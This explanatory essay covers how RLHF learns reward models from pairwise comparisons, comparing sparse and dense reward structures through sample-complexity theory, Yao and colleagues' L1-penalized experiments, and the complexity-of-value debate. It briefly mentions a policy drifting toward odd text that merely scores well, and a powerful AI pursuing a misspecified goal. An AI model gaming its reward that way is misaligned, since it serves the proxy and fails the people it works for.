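# Sparse and dense reward structure in RLHF, and how much preference data reward learning needs

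## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and what sparse and dense mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what a good output is. Most people would struggle to define a helpful answer, but they can usually say which of two answers helped them more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system toward a goal. The method depends on a reward function, a rule that gives every response a score, which developers have to infer from people's choices. This rule may depend on a handful of properties of a response or on thousands of them, which affects how many human judgments developers need.

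### The three steps

RLHF starts with comparisons. A language model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the best one. Some projects have people rank several responses at once. According to *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), OpenAI split each ranking for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, into all its pairs, so a ranking of four responses counted as six comparisons.

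Next, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a guess at the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the model so that the response people chose tends to get the higher number.

In the last step the reward model takes over from the human judges. The language model under training, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, produces responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy toward odd text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give the standard form. For each prompt, the policy π should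 maximise the average, over its own responses y, of

r̂(y) − β · log( π(y) / μ(y) )

where r̂ is the learned reward, μ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the policy produces ten times as often as the starting model did loses 2.3β from its score. With β at 0.1, then, it has to earn 0.23 more reward for the shift to pay. (A rival method, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model.)

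### From a reward to a choice

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap grows, the chance that the higher-reward response is preferred approaches 100% without reaching it, which allows for people being inconsistent, distracted or unsure. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, treat Bradley-Terry as one of the random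 utility models, in which the response with more reward is more likely to win but the exact curve can vary. The true reward, r*, is the reward function assumed to generate people's choices. The learned reward, r̂, is an estimate of r*, normally the one under which the recorded choices are most probable.

The theory also needs a form for r, and the usual choice is linear:

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

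The vector x describes the response by d features, and θ holds one weight for each. In a language model, x is usually the last hidden layer, the list of numbers that the output layer takes as input. Nobody designed these numbers to have particular meanings. The list has 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B, the small Meta model that Yao and colleagues used in some of their experiments.

Features that a person can read make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose someone asks when to prune an apple tree. Response A is 300 words long, uses a bulleted list and gets the season right. Response B is 200 words long and warm in tone, but names the wrong season. Neither refuses to answer. The weights below are invented.

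| Feature | Weight | A | B | Contribution to r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in hundreds of words | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulleted list | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Warm tone | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |

Response A gets a reward of 2.1 and response B gets 1.0. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that people will pick A about three times in four.

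### Why comparisons are scarce

Reward learning reverses this calculation, inferring the weights from the choices. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It also doesn't record the reason. A vote for A could reflect the correct season, the list, the extra length, or a misclick. Estimating the size of the reward gap also takes many votes. If a hundred people judged the apple-tree pair, sampling noise alone could put A's share anywhere from about 66% to 84%, which corresponds to a reward difference between roughly 0.7 and 1.6. Those hundred judgments would cover only one pair, and they would not show how much each of the five features contributed to the difference.

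*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that asking for numeric scores instead of comparisons helps less than one would expect, given that a score carries more information. In their models, the error shrinks at the same rate with both kinds of data, apart from a constant factor, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each single judgment is. Practitioners have mostly settled on comparisons. Some early projects let people grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the grades to a plain choice before training the reward model.

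Each human comparison provides little information, and collecting them is expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, and he expects teams to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. He also thinks comparisons work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, though he acknowledges that there is little public documentation of this. If he is right, a dataset loses some of its value each time the model changes. Many newcomers to RLHF use judgments from another AI model instead of human data.

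### How the number of features sets the number of comparisons

To say how many comparisons are enough, one needs a measure of how wrong a learned reward is. The standard measure takes each pair in the data, computes the reward difference under the learned reward and under the true one, squares the discrepancy, and averages over all n pairs:

error = average of [ (r̂(A) − r̂(B)) − (r*(A) − r*(B)) ]²

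If the learned reward difference for the apple-tree pair were 0.8 instead of the true 1.1, the pair would add 0.09 to the sum, and the predicted preference for A would be 69% instead of 75%.

This measure counts mistakes only where the compared responses differ. Neither apple-tree response is a refusal, so even a very wrong weight on refusal adds no error on that pair, and if no pair in the dataset differed in refusal, the mistake would not affect the measured error at all. It could still do damage later, once the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the data, so a small estimation error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons go into the estimate. Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate,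 which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly.

With d features and n comparisons, the squared error shrinks in proportion to d/n. Shah and colleagues proved this for the simplest case, where each of d items has its own quality score, which amounts to one feature per item. They showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate achieves this rate and that no other estimator can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor, which makes d/n the minimax rate. Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to responses with arbitrary features. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

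Intuitively, the noise in each choice affects every weight the fit can adjust. After n comparisons, each independent direction among the features has a squared error of order 1/n, so the total over d directions is of order d/n.

Doubling the number of features doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy. For example, rm-static, one of the public datasets that Yao and colleagues use, has 76,300 comparisons. With 2,048 features, the ratio of features to comparisons, d/n, is about 0.027. Keeping that ratio with 4,096 features would take 152,600 comparisons. Halving the typical mistake in a reward difference takes four times as many comparisons, because the error is a squared quantity.

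Two qualifications apply to any result that relies on the d/n rate. First, the constant in front of d/n can be large when rewards are far apart, because lopsided choices give little information about the size of the gap. If A beats B 99 times in 100, it is hard to tell a gap of 4.6 from a gap of 6. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, raising the largest permitted reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the constant by nearly 900, though this is an upper bound and the real effect may be smaller. Second, the proofs take the features as fixed and fit only θ, while InstructGPT's developers also trained the network that produced the features, as Zhu and colleagues point out in a footnote. Strictly, d/n describes fitting only the last layer, so applying it to a reward model that trains a billion other parameters at the same time is an extrapolation.

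### Sparse, dense and low-rank rewards

The d/n rate treats every feature as a possible contributor. The words "sparse" and "dense" describe whether every feature actually contributes. The table compares two versions of the apple-tree reward with a pair of directions from which one can build many people's rewards.

| Feature | Dense reward | Sparse reward | Direction u | Direction v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
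| Length | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Refusal | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bulleted list | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warm tone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A reward is sparse when only k of the d features have non-zero weight and k is much smaller than d. In the sparse column, k is 2 and the sparsity ratio k/d is 0.4, which is high only because the example is small. Two features out of 2,048 would give a ratio of 0.1%. Nobody needs to know beforehand which k features matter, or what k is. Sparse rewards can be learned from less preference data, since Yao and colleagues prove that k·log(d/k) replaces d in the rate for such rewards.

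A reward is dense when many or all of the features have weights that matter, though it can be debatable which ones do. For example, a reward with two large weights and two thousand tiny ones has no zero weights, but whether to call it sparse depends on how much the tiny weights add up to.

Both rewards in the table give the apple-tree pair a difference of exactly 1.1, so both predict the same 75% preference rate, and no number of judgments on that pair could distinguish them. That requires a pair for which their predictions differ, such as two correct answers of equal length, one with a list and a warm tone and the other with neither. The dense reward predicts that people will prefer the first answer 65% of the time, while the sparse reward predicts 50%. Telling 65% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about fifty judgments, which test only two of the five features.

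Low-rank rewards apply when different people have different rewards. Suppose each person's weights are a multiple of direction u, which is mostly about substance, plus a multiple of direction v, which is mostly about manner. A person with one part of each has exactly the dense reward in the table. A person with one part of u and three of v puts a large weight (1.0) on warmth and would pick response A only 62% of the time. Each of these rewards can use all five features, so none of them has to be sparse, but once the directions are known, two numbers are enough to specify each person's reward. For 500 people and 2,048 features, separate rewards would need about a million weights, while rewards that share two directions would need about five thousand numbers.

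Whether a reward is sparse or dense depends on the features used to describe it, so a claim that a reward is sparse needs to specify those features. Correctness is a single feature in a human-readable list, but inside a language model it may be spread over hundreds of coordinates of the hidden layer. A reward that is sparse in readable features can therefore be dense in hidden ones. Some researchers try to get around this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden layer as a longer list of candidate features, with only a few active at a time.

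### Rewards that are sparse in time

In an older reinforcement learning sense, unrelated to features, a "sparse reward" is one that seldom arrives. The usual reward model in RLHF gives an end-of-response reward, which is one score for the finished text. If the text is 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, the score doesn't indicate which of them earned it. A per-token reward gives a score at every token, and some reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning.

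The two properties vary independently. A reward that depends only on correctness can come once at the end or in parts as the answer is written, and so can a reward that draws on all 2,048 hidden features. The number of features with nonzero weight governs how many human comparisons it takes to learn the reward. Timing governs how many responses the policy has to sample, and the reward model has to score, before training can identify which parts of a response were good. This sampling and scoring takes compute, but a reward model can score a million responses without another human judgment. From here on, "sparse" and "dense" refer to features.

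### What is in dispute

Yao and colleagues assume that a few considerations settle most of what a person prefers in any one situation, as when a phone buyer looks mainly at price, camera and interface. If so, the d/n rate greatly overstates the data that reward learning needs. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, presents the opposite picture. It lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture, among the things a reward model compresses into one number. Lambert describes preference data as capturing "a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions". The disagreement is partly about measurement, including how much of recorded preference a few features can predict and whether zeros in a learned reward reflect zeros in the true one or merely a shortage of data. Results from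 larger datasets are also relevant, because a reward that really rested on a few features should stop improving fairly early as comparisons accumulate. Policy training matters too, because it may change the structure of the reward it starts from and it optimizes heavily for the features that reward includes. The omitted features might be noise, or they might be things people care about that seldom differed between the two responses being compared.

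## The case that few features carry the reward

The case for sparse rewards starts from everyday choices. Besides the phone buyer, Yao and colleagues give the example of a reader who picks articles because they contain a few key words. If the feature list has one yes-or-no entry for each word in a large vocabulary, almost all of that reader's weights are zero. In their summary for general readers, they write that "people usually care about only a few key factors when making choices".

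The claim is that these factors are few and that an estimator can find them from the comparisons. Yao and colleagues motivate the claim with examples and don't cite studies of how people judge text. Support has to come from older work in psychology, reinforcement learning and signal processing, and from testing whether methods that assume sparsity predict preferences better.

### Older versions of the idea

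Psychologists have long argued that people can decide well on little information. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein made a well-known version of this case in 1996 with take-the-best, an example of what they call fast and frugal heuristics. Someone using it to choose between two options considers cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first cue on which they differ. In their simulations of judging which of two German cities is larger, take-the-best was right about as often as multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together.

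This is only partial support for sparse rewards. Questions about city size have right answers, and the simulations tested whether the rule works, not whether people follow it. Take-the-best is also not strictly sparse. A later cue decides whenever the earlier ones tie, so over many pairs every cue decides some of them. To reproduce the rule with five yes-or-no cues, a linear reward needs weights such as 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each weight exceeds the sum of the later ones and none is zero. Still, if each cue independently differs in half of all pairs, the first three cues settle 87.5% of the choices, so a reward with only three non-zero weights would come close to the rule.

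Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning turned to sparsity for a different reason. Their methods infer a reward function from behaviour instead of comparisons. Given recordings of someone driving, for example, the task is to find a reward under which that driving is optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The main difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any behaviour without explaining it.

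Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the candidates. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes their two criteria. The expert's action should beat the next best action by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small in total absolute size. The second criterion is an L1 penalty, which tends to leave a reward in only a few states. Because this version of the problem has one feature per state, a reward that is sparse in features also seldom arrives. Ng and Russell offered the penalty as a heuristic for finding simple explanations, not as a finding that people's rewards are simple.

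Later work has given the heuristic more mathematical support. If the penalty is too heavy, the solution collapses to the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell were trying to avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set the penalty to get the sparsest reward that isn't all zero, and *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives formal guarantees for another L1-penalized formulation.

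Not all researchers favour sparsity, though. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) names "degenerate or sparse rewards" as the main source of ambiguity, because they fail to separate the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour, and it adds constraints to rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object to relying on simplicity at all. If an agent isn't fully rational, quite different combinations of preferences and errors can produce the same behaviour, and they argue that choosing the simplest combination doesn't identify the true one. The objection carries over to RLHF because annotators get tired and take shortcuts, so a short list of features that predicts their votes might describe the shortcuts and not what they value.

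Most of the mathematics comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Suppose a signal has d entries and each measurement returns a weighted sum of them. Recovering an arbitrary signal takes d measurements. If only k entries are non-zero, on the order of k·log(d/k) suitably varied measurements are enough, and minimizing the sum of the entries' absolute values, subject to matching the measurements, recovers the signal efficiently. In reward learning, the unknown signal is the weight vector θ, and each compared pair measures one reward difference.

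A person's choice gives a noisy indication of the sign of the difference in reward between two responses, but not its size. One-bit compressed sensing also works with measurements reduced to their signs. Without noise, signs can reveal the direction of θ but not its length, since doubling every weight leaves every sign unchanged. The noise in human choices provides some information about the length, because people pick the better response more consistently when the difference is larger. Yao and colleagues point out that their error rates have the same order as those of ordinary compressed sensing, even though each comparison yields at most one bit.

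### The cost of finding the features

Yao and colleagues call their model the sparse random utility model:

P(A beats B) = F( θ · (x_A − x_B) / s ), where at most k entries of θ are non-zero

F is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model and the normal cumulative distribution function in the older Thurstone-Mosteller model. The number s sets how noisy the choices are. The constant B caps the length of the weight vector, and L caps the distance between the feature vectors of any two responses, so no reward difference can exceed B times L. The theory takes the features and the pairs as fixed, so the only randomness is in people's answers.

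Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator, a constant times k·log(d/k)/n. The proof constructs many candidate rewards that are far enough apart that confusing two of them causes a large error, yet close enough that n comparisons can't reliably distinguish them. Strictly, d in this bound is the number of independent directions in which the compared responses differ, which can be much smaller than the number of features. As written, the proof is fully convincing only for uncorrelated features. With correlated features, the candidates are sparse along rotated axes and may be dense in the original features.

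The logarithm comes from having to find out which features matter. If the 92 features with non-zero weights, out of 2,048, were already known, fitting their weights would leave an error of order 92/n. Otherwise, the comparisons must also identify the right set from about 10^162 possibilities. That takes about 540 yes-or-no answers, even if every answer is free of noise and every question is perfectly chosen. In general, the natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from d lies between k·ln(d/k) and k·ln(d/k) + k.

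The next table gives the size of this term for a hidden layer of 2,048 coordinates. The figures are arithmetic from the formula.

| Features that matter (k) | Share of 2,048 | k·ln(d/k) | How many times smaller than d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 14 | 148 |
| 20 | 1% | 93 | 22 |
| 92 | 4.5% | 285 | 7 |
| 154 | 7.5% | 399 | 5 |

The last two rows correspond to shares of non-zero weights that Yao and colleagues found in their experiments. At 92 features, sparsity makes the term that drives the error about seven times smaller. Increasing the candidate features from 2,048 to 4,096 while k stays at 92 raises the term by only 22%, from 285 to 349, whereas the dense rate doubles.

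### From trying every subset to the L1 penalty

One estimator that achieves this rate fits the weights by maximum likelihood for every set of k features, with all other weights held at zero, then keeps the set that makes the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this limit on the number of non-zero weights an L0 constraint. Yao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimator's error is at most a constant times k·log(d/k)/n, so it matches the lower bound.

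An estimator that fits every possible set of k features is too slow to run at a realistic size. Choosing 3 features from 20 takes 1,140 separate fits, which a laptop can manage, but choosing 92 from 2,048 takes about 10^162. The estimator also requires k as an input. It serves as a benchmark for practical methods.

The practical method is the L1 penalty. It chooses the weights that minimize

−(average log-likelihood of the choices) + β · ( |θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d| )

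The L1 penalty adds β to the loss for each unit of absolute weight. A weight therefore moves away from zero only if the first small step improves the fit by more than β per unit, and features with weaker evidence stay at exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights, by contrast, is negligible near zero, so it shrinks weights without eliminating them. The L1 problem is also convex, so standard algorithms can solve it without searching through subsets of features, and nobody has to specify k.

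Someone has to choose β. In a finite dataset, even an irrelevant feature will correlate slightly with choices by chance. These chance correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but the largest of them grows with the number of irrelevant features, by a factor of about √log d. Setting β slightly above the largest one keeps the noise out. In simulations with 100 features and between 10 and 100,000 comparisons, Yao and colleagues found the lowest errors where β fell roughly as 1/√n. They say the best choice in practice remains unclear.

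This estimator has two proven rates. The slow rate, √(k·log(d)/n), applies however strongly the features are correlated. Because of the square root, halving the typical mistake in a reward difference takes sixteen times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed at the optimal rate. The fast rate, k·log(d)/n, is nearly optimal, but the gap matters at this scale. For 92 features out of 2,048, the theorem's exact term, k·ln(2d), is 765. That is 2.7 times smaller than d, compared with seven times smaller for the L0 estimator.

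The fast rate also depends on an assumption about the data called the restricted eigenvalue condition. Roughly, any weight change concentrated on a few features must noticeably change the predicted reward differences. In the paper's version, the average squared change in those differences must be at least half the sum of the squared changes in the weights.

Near-duplicate features violate this condition. Suppose the list includes both a response's word count and its token count. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves almost every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons can't be used to tell which feature people respond to. If two features each have a mean squared difference of 1 between compared responses and their differences have correlation ρ, this change gives a ratio of 1 − ρ, so any correlation above 0.5 violates the condition. A language model's hidden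 coordinates aren't designed to be independent, and Yao and colleagues don't report checking the condition on the hidden layers they used. Where the condition fails, the slow rate still applies, so predictions can be good even if the penalty's choice between two correlated features is nearly arbitrary.

### What the constants do to the theorems

A rate describes how the error shrinks, which leaves open how large it is at any particular n. For the L0-constrained estimator, the full upper bound is

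error ≤ 24 · (ω²s²/γ²) · ( k·ln(d/k) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, and ω and γ describe the steepness and curvature of the logarithm of F over the range of possible reward differences. For Bradley-Terry with B, L and s all equal to 1, Yao and colleagues give ω = 0.73 and γ = 0.10. They don't insert these values into the bound, but doing so makes the factor 24 · 0.73² / 0.10², or about 1,279. Multiplying this by 285 and ignoring the small δ term gives a bound of about 365,000/n.

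With these constants, true and estimated reward differences are each at most 1 in size, so they can differ by at most 2 on any pair, and the squared error can't exceed 4. The bound drops below 4 only at about 91,000 comparisons, so it is uninformative with fewer. An estimate with every weight at zero is a stricter benchmark, because it uses no data and has a squared error of at most 1. The bound falls below 1 only after about 365,000 comparisons. The full rm-static dataset has 76,300 comparisons, too few to reach either threshold.

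The bounds for the L1 penalty don't support the argument at small n either. By the same kind of arithmetic, the slow-rate bound can't beat the all-zero estimate at 95% confidence with fewer than about 4,800 comparisons, even in the most favourable case. The fast-rate bound has the additional problem that L grows with the square root of d, although the paper treats it as a constant. Applied to one feature at a time, the restricted eigenvalue condition requires every feature to have a mean squared difference of at least 0.5. Over 2,048 features that adds up to 1,024, so L has to be at least 32. Shrinking the weights to compensate keeps reward differences within 1, but the bound then takes about 1.3 million comparisons to drop below 4.

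Loose constants are normal in proofs of this kind, and the real error may be far smaller than the bounds allow. The lower bound is also loose, with a constant more than 100,000 times smaller than the upper bound's. The theorems are good evidence about how the data requirement grows with k and d, but they can't by themselves explain an improvement at 800 to 3,200 comparisons, where Yao and colleagues report their largest gains on human data.

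### What the experiments found

In their first experiments, Yao and colleagues used synthetic data from a simulated person whose reward depended on k of 100 features, chosen at random. They drew the k weights from a normal distribution and scaled the whole weight vector to length 1. They then drew the features of each response uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated choices from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the L1-penalized estimator had a lower error than plain maximum likelihood. Its advantage grew as the share of relevant features fell, and was largest when there were few comparisons. This confirms that the penalty works when the reward is sparse by construction and the features are independent, but human preferences may not meet either condition.

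For human preferences, they used two datasets. In rm-static, people chose between machine-written responses. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) consists of naturally occurring, human-written text. They trained reward models from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, and added Llama-3.2-3B in an appendix. They applied the L1 penalty only to the last layer. Accuracy was the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response got the higher reward.

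One set of runs used full fine-tuning, which trains the entire network. Each figure in the table is an average over five random seeds, or three for the largest model.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, L1 | SHP, no penalty | SHP, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

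The gains range from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. They are probably somewhat overstated, because the L1 columns report the best of 13 values of β while the baseline had only one setting, and the highest of 13 noisy averages will tend to beat a single one even if the penalty does nothing. To reduce this problem, Yao and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to accuracy across all values of β for the two smaller models on rm-static, and estimated a gain of 0.9 points for both. They also found that the penalty helped over a wide range of β, so selection is unlikely to account for all of the gain. The effect is still modest compared with that of model size, since moving from the 1B to the 3B Llama model without any penalty raised accuracy on rm-static by 1.6 points.

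Full fine-tuning is also a poor test of the theory because the proofs assume fixed features, while a trainable network can change its features to suit the penalty.

The frozen-backbone experiments are closer to the theorems. The researchers kept all of Llama-3.2-1B fixed and trained only the 2,048 weights of the last layer. They set β to 0.5/√n without tuning it and averaged the results over five trials. The L1-penalized model was more accurate than the baseline at every sample size on both datasets, and they report an improvement of 3% or more.

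With 800 comparisons, the penalty left about 4.5% of the weights non-zero on rm-static and 4.2% on SHP, or roughly 92 and 86 features. With 3,200 comparisons the shares rose to 7.5% and 7.2%, or about 154 and 147 features. These counts depend on β and n as well as on people's preferences, so they aren't direct estimates of k.

It makes sense that the penalty helps most here, because an unpenalized fit with 2,048 adjustable weights and 800 comparisons can reproduce nearly every training choice, including the accidental ones. Almost any restraint on the weights should therefore help. The most informative comparison would be with a tuned penalty on squared weights, which shrinks them without setting any to zero. Yao and colleagues list a fixed weight decay of 0.1, which has a similar effect, but they don't report varying it. If a squared penalty did equally well, the 3% would support regularization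 in general rather than sparse preferences in particular. If L1 still did better, the case for sparsity would be much stronger.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The theorems take the pairs as given, so well-chosen pairs might reveal the relevant features sooner. Suppose one feature out of 2,048 matters, people answer without noise and they can report indifference. An experimenter could then show two responses that differ in half the features, see whether anyone has a preference, discard the half that doesn't matter and repeat, finding the feature in eleven comparisons. With 92 relevant features, the counting argument still applies, so no scheme based on two-way answers can reliably identify an arbitrary set in fewer than about 540 comparisons.

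*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) develops a method of this kind for searching a database. It assumes that a user scores items by a sparse linear rule, and its algorithm, FHDR, uses the user's answers to questions to find which attributes count. With enough answers, it returns the user's favourite item. If the user stops early, it returns a short list with a small regret ratio, which measures how far the best item on the list falls short of the favourite. The method suits the phone buyer because a database can supply phones that differ in known attributes. It is harder to apply to language models, because nobody can write a response that changes only one of the 2,048 hidden coordinates.

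A larger literature covers sparse bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option described by many features and observes its reward. *Navigating Sparsities in High-Dimensional Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Chen and Zheng, 2025) studies the case where there are at least as many features as rounds. Learning is generally impossible in this case, so researchers have to assume some structure. One common assumption is that few weights are non-zero, as in Yao and colleagues' model. The other is that the options vary mainly along a few directions, though every weight may be non-zero. Earlier algorithms could use only one kind of structure at a time. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, HOPE, can use both, partly because it estimates the reward of the option at hand instead of trying to recover the whole weight vector.

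The second assumption weakens the link between learning from little data and sparse preferences. If the responses in a dataset differ in only a few main ways, a small number of comparisons may be enough to predict choices among them, even if the reward is dense. The lower bound of Yao and colleagues supports this, since it depends on how many directions the pairs cover. But HOPE receives numerical rewards, not comparisons, and it gathers data by trying the options in a fixed rotation. It therefore provides little guidance on how much less data RLHF developers would need if they chose pairs cleverly.

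### Follow-up work and open problems

*SparseRM* (2025) applies the idea to features from a sparse autoencoder. It identifies the features related to preference and trains a single-layer reward head on them with limited preference data. The frozen-backbone experiments instead applied the L1 penalty to raw hidden coordinates, in which even a reward with few readable features can be dense. *SparseRM* reports accurate preference predictions with far fewer trained parameters than a conventional reward model, but this doesn't by itself establish the k·log(d/k) reduction in comparisons.

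Yao and colleagues leave two problems for future work. One is whether a policy trained on a sparse reward model is close to the best achievable, which accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't measure. The other is how to extend their results to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model whose last layer could be penalized.

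## The case that the reward is spread across many features

Yao and colleagues argue from single choices, such as buying a phone, but people who expect a dense reward usually argue from the whole range of things that people care about. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, fair distribution and adventure. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, uses his list to argue that most of these values don't reduce to one another. For instance, giving people a little more freedom may make them happier, but a powerful enough system that optimized only for happiness would produce it in more direct ways.

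### Complexity and fragility

The best-known version of this argument is *Value is Fragile*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing of worth. His examples each leave out one value. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay its single best experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not the real thing, would settle for the feeling. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that no conscious being would enjoy. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that all of them would be.

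Arbital sets the argument out as four premises:

1. A highly capable system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't lead it to human values (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Human values consist of a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates.
3. Attempts to compress these facts into one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure, fail. No simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes either.
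4. Small errors in the specification can destroy most of the value. A system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%.

If all four hold, nobody can write down a short goal that achieves even a fifth of what is possible.

The support for these premises varies. Arbital supports the independence of the facts with an example in which someone explains worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world, and each correction requires a fact that the earlier ones didn't imply. Arbital's argument for incompressibility is that very few strings of 1,000 bytes have a description even ten bytes shorter. This is weak on its own, because human values aren't a random string. Evolution and culture produced them, and both could have left regularities. *On the fragility of values* disputes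 the fragility premise, arguing that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the danger lies in defining them. A commenter there also disputes the premise, on the grounds that a system can produce plenty of something it isn't maximising, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide.

Complexity in this argument means the length of a full description of the reward, not the number of features with nonzero weight. A reward that weights 2,048 features equally is dense, but its weights can be described in one line. A reward with a single feature called "good answer" is as sparse as possible, but describing it fully means describing that feature, which is complex. The argument therefore supports a dense reward only when the features are fairly simple, such as length, tone or the presence of a list.

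Yudkowsky's examples also suggest that some values multiply rather than add. He thinks discoveries are worth nothing if nobody experiences them. A linear reward with one feature for discovery and another for experience can't express this without a third feature for their combination. Twenty basic features form 190 pairs, so a short list of considerations can still produce a dense reward.

These arguments concern the goals of a very powerful AI, whereas few comparisons of chatbot answers depend on freedom or beauty. The arguments make it plausible that a reward covering every kind of prompt needs many features, but they don't show how much each feature contributes to annotators' choices.

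### Whether pretraining already supplies the complexity

Even if human values are complex, preference comparisons may not have to supply that complexity. A language model reads an enormous amount of human writing before preference training, and it may already represent the relevant concepts. Matthew Barnett makes this case against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argues that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. In his view, GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome and ask GPT-4 to judge it. He concludes that the complexity of value mostly shows that developers have to get an AI to learn values instead of coding them by hand.

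*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper cited by a commenter on Barnett's post, points out that the reward model starts as a copy of the pretrained model and so should contain everything the pretrained model has learned. Suppose one of its internal concepts is "an answer that a thoughtful person would approve of". The reward is then sparse in the model's concepts, with k equal to 1, and the comparisons only have to pick out that concept. Choosing one concept from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers if every answer is right, and at least about a hundred if each is right only 75% of the time.

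Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he argued, is getting a value into a system's preferences rather than its model of the world. Others on his side add that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a wrong preference. Another participant compared Barnett's proposal to an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good, which is also short but doesn't make a powerful AI act on the answer. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger lacks the context of the decision, whereas a language model built into the AI would have it.

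Barnett had said from the start that he wasn't claiming GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later, he blamed careless wording for some of the confusion and restated his point as a claim about behaviour, that language models usually do what users mean instead of following instructions to a disastrous literal extreme. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on the original post, accepted that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the open question was whether more powerful systems would do so robustly, including under much stronger optimisation.

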